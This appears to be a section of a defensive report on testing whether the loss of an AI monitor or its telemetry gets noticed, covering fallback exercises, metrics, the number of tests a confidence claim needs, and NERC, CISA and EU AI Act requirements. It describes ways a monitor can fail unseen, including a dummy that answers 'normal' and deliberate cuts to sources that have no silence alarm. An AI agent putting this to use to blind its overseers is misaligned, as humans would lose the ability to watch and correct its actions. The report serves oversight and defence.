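Stopping the AI monitor shows whether anything detects that it has stopped. Telemetry is still stored during the test, so the company can run the monitor on it afterwards. Until the monitor is back on, the company should hold irreversible agent actions and have a second monitor or a person watch the rest.

The tester can make the monitor fail in several ways. If it stops completely, a program that checks for running processes should detect the failure. If it freezes but still counts as running, the company needs a heartbeat that passes through the monitor to detect the problem. The tester can also replace the monitor with a dummy that answers "normal" to everything at the usual rate. Both checks would then pass, and only a canary would expose the failure.

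*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries, covers AI in systems that control physical equipment. CISA advises testing such AI on dedicated infrastructure first, and in production only after sufficient testing there. This order is safer, but the early results may not hold in production. For example, OpenAI's telemetry change of December 2024 passed its test because the test cluster was too small to reveal the overload that later occurred in production.

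A planned stop is also simpler than a real outage, in which the login service, network and paging system may fail along with the monitor. Testers can use the checklist of shared components to choose what else to switch off in later tests.

### Running on fallback alone

In the most demanding exercise, staff work without the main monitor and rely entirely on fallback monitoring for several hours. An observer in another room should keep the full view and end the exercise if conditions pass a limit the company has set in writing. Testers should also plant canaries during the exercise, because a quiet shift doesn't show that the fallback would catch anything.

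In a factory or power plant, the exercise should make staff use their manual skills. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode these skills and suggests training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings and their own senses.

Grid operators have a similar duty for the loss of a control centre. NERC's *Standard EOP-008-1*, an older version of the rule, requires an annual test that measures the time from a simulated loss to full backup operation and runs the backup for at least two continuous hours. The later *EOP-008-2* allows up to two hours for the move to the backup. In 2003, the cascade began 112 minutes after FirstEnergy's last valid alarm, so a utility could meet this limit and still be too late. Staff actions during the switch therefore matter a great deal, and NERC requires a written process for that period.

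A two-hour exercise can also be too short to reveal a growing backlog. Suppose agents propose 50 actions an hour during fallback and one reviewer can check 40. After two hours only 20 actions are waiting, which looks manageable, but after a day there are 240, or six hours of work. Companies also tend to bring in extra people for an exercise, and should record how many they used.

### What to measure

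These results come from 20 invented cuts, with an agent that performs 20 actions a minute.

| Measure | How to count it | Typical cut | Worst cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses noticed | Cuts that staff or software flagged, out of all cuts | 20 of 20 overall | |
| Time to notice | From the event time of the first missing record to the first alert | 4 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time to fallback | From the first alert until the restrictions take effect | 2 minutes | 9 minutes |
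| Actions left unreviewed | The agent's rate multiplied by the sum of both times | 120 | 800 |
| Records recovered | Complete records restored, out of all records withheld | 99 per cent | 70 per cent |

The worst cut matters more than the typical one, because real losses may resemble it. If the register allows that source a delay of only five minutes, a cut that took 31 minutes to notice should count as a miss, which lowers the score to 19 of 20. The company should set these deadlines before the tests, or it will be tempted to choose deadlines it has already met.

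The average time to notice a cut also needs to include the cuts that nobody noticed. If staff notice four cuts after five minutes each and never notice a fifth that lasts an hour, the average is five minutes without the fifth cut and 16 minutes if it is counted as a full hour. Even 16 minutes is too low, because staff might have taken much longer to notice the fifth cut if it had continued.

The company should report false alarms about lost telemetry alongside these results. A system that raises an alarm every few minutes will flag every planned cut, but staff will soon stop reading its alarms.

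### How many tests a claim needs

A perfect score in a small number of tests supports only a modest claim. If a system notices a share *p* of losses, and the tests are independent, the chance that it notices all of *n* planned cuts is

*pⁿ*

A system that misses one loss in 20 therefore has a 36 per cent chance of noticing 20 cuts in a row. To make a claim at 95 per cent confidence, the tester looks for the lowest *p* that would still produce a perfect score at least 5 per cent of the time:

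*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 cuts, this is 0.861, so the company can claim that it notices at least 86 per cent of losses like those it tested, but not all of them. If it missed one of the 20, it could claim only 78 per cent.

| Claim at 95 per cent confidence | Cuts needed if none is missed | Cuts needed if one is missed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80 per cent noticed | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90 per cent noticed | 29 | 46 |
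| At least 95 per cent noticed | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99 per cent noticed | 299 | 473 |

Completing 299 tests takes less than two weeks with automatic canaries running once an hour, about 14 months with one planned telemetry cut every working day, and 75 years with four whole-monitor tests a year. A company therefore cannot prove 99 per cent reliability this way for its largest exercises, and has to rely on frequent tests of the parts and on evidence that the parts work together.

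The formula also requires tests that resemble the losses the company wants to detect. If all 299 cuts affect machines behind the same collector, they are closer to one test repeated many times. Testers should draw sources and forms of loss at random from the register, and restart the count after a major change to the monitor or the log path. They should fix the number of tests in advance, since a team that keeps going until it gets 20 successes in a row will eventually get them by luck.

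Random tests are a poor check against deliberate cuts, because an attacker won't choose a source at random. If one source in 100 has no working silence alarm, 20 random cuts have an 82 per cent chance of missing it. The company should also give the register to a team of testers and ask them to find a loss that nobody would notice. A single such loss shows a weakness, but the testers may fail to find one that exists.

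### What rules and guidance require

North American grid operators have the clearest legal duty to notice a monitoring failure. NERC's *TOP-010-1* requires transmission operators and balancing authorities (which keep supply and demand equal) to have an alarm process monitor that notifies their control-room staff when the alarm processor fails. NERC places the same duty on reliability coordinators, the role MISO had in 2003.

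NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) lists heartbeats and watchdogs (programs that react when another program stops responding) as examples of alarm process monitors. The monitor may be part of the same system as the alarm processor, but the two must not fail at the same time. NERC removed the word "independent" from the requirement for clarity, so operators don't have to buy a separate system. NERC also requires a procedure for judging data quality and showing it to operators. One possible criterion is whether a measurement has stayed the same for a set time, which would have applied to FirstEnergy's flat strip charts.

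The weak point is the evidence NERC accepts as proof of compliance, which can be operator logs, computer printouts or system specifications. NERC's revised standard, *TOP-010-1(i)*, keeps this wording. A utility can therefore comply by showing that it has an alarm process monitor, without stopping the alarm processor to check that the notice arrives. If the processor fails and no notice arrives, that is a violation, but by then the operators have already been working without knowing that their alarms had failed.

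The European Union's AI Act sets logging and human-oversight duties for high-risk AI systems. Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, list five ways to fall short of the logging duties in Articles 12 and 19:

- leaving out required types of event;
- leaving out required fields;
- keeping logs for less than six months;
- logging by hand or only by sampling;
- failing to link logs to the version of the system.

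They also cover oversight, where people must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output in time. None of the five logging failures is an unnoticed loss of logs. The list is a research team's interpretation, so it doesn't settle what the Act requires.

Driouich and colleagues built software that checks companies' answers to compliance questionnaires for such failures. In their test, it compared the stated retention period with the six-month minimum without error. But a company could truthfully report a six-month retention policy even if one of its logs had been empty for months.

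An amending law postponed the start of the EU's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

Government guidance on logging covers retention more fully than testing. In August 2024, CISA (2024) announced *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, joint guidance from agencies in nine countries, led by the Australian cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC). ASD's ACSC notes that organisations can take up to 18 months to discover an incident. By then, a company that keeps logs for only the six months in the AI Act could have lost the first year of evidence.

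ASD's ACSC warns that late logs delay detection and that the central system for analysing logs can be a single point of failure. Its list of suspicious events includes unexpected clearing of logs and changes to the settings of log-management software. Both usually leave a record, but a source that stops sending logs does not. ASD's ACSC does not ask organisations to disconnect a source to test whether anyone notices.

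The Government of Canada's *Event Logging Guidance* includes verifying that logging is enabled and active, and it refers to a security control for responding to failures in audit processing. Verification shows that logging worked on the day of the check, but it doesn't show whether anyone would notice if logging later stopped.

In its guidance on AI in physical systems, CISA recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs and having a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control. It also advises operators to define thresholds for switching back, such as when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits, and to include AI failures in their incident plans. The fallback advice is sound, but a threshold on outputs may not trigger a switch when telemetry is missing, because a monitor without data can keep returning "normal". The guidance is voluntary, and in it CISA doesn't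 recommend testing whether staff would notice lost logs.

An organisation can therefore follow all this guidance without ever testing whether it would notice a loss of telemetry. Buyers and auditors who want proof that it would have to require that proof in their contracts or audit plans.

### Detecting loss of view, and published results

According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Loss of View* (2025, last changed May 2026), there is still no standard method for detecting loss of view in industrial control systems. Operators can detect many individual losses, for example with the heartbeats that NERC mentions. But no single test covers damaged field units, locked controllers and frozen displays, and a supplier that claims to detect loss of view has no MITRE method to cite.

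Results from planned exercises would help operators compare their arrangements, but the best publicly available figures come from real failures, such as OpenAI's missing audit logs and Microsoft's lost security logs. OpenAI's replay of the July incident is closer to an exercise, but it tested whether the monitor recognised bad behaviour in records that had arrived, not whether anyone would notice missing records. Grid operators document their annual backup tests, but NERC designed those tests for the loss of a control centre, and a good result doesn't show that staff would notice if an alarm processor stopped producing alarms.

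Anyone judging a particular system should therefore ask for its test records instead of a summary score, because "all tests passed" could describe 299 unannounced cuts across the register or one announced cut on a Tuesday morning. For every planned cut, the records should give its form, whether staff knew about it in advance, how long they took to notice it and what they failed to recover.
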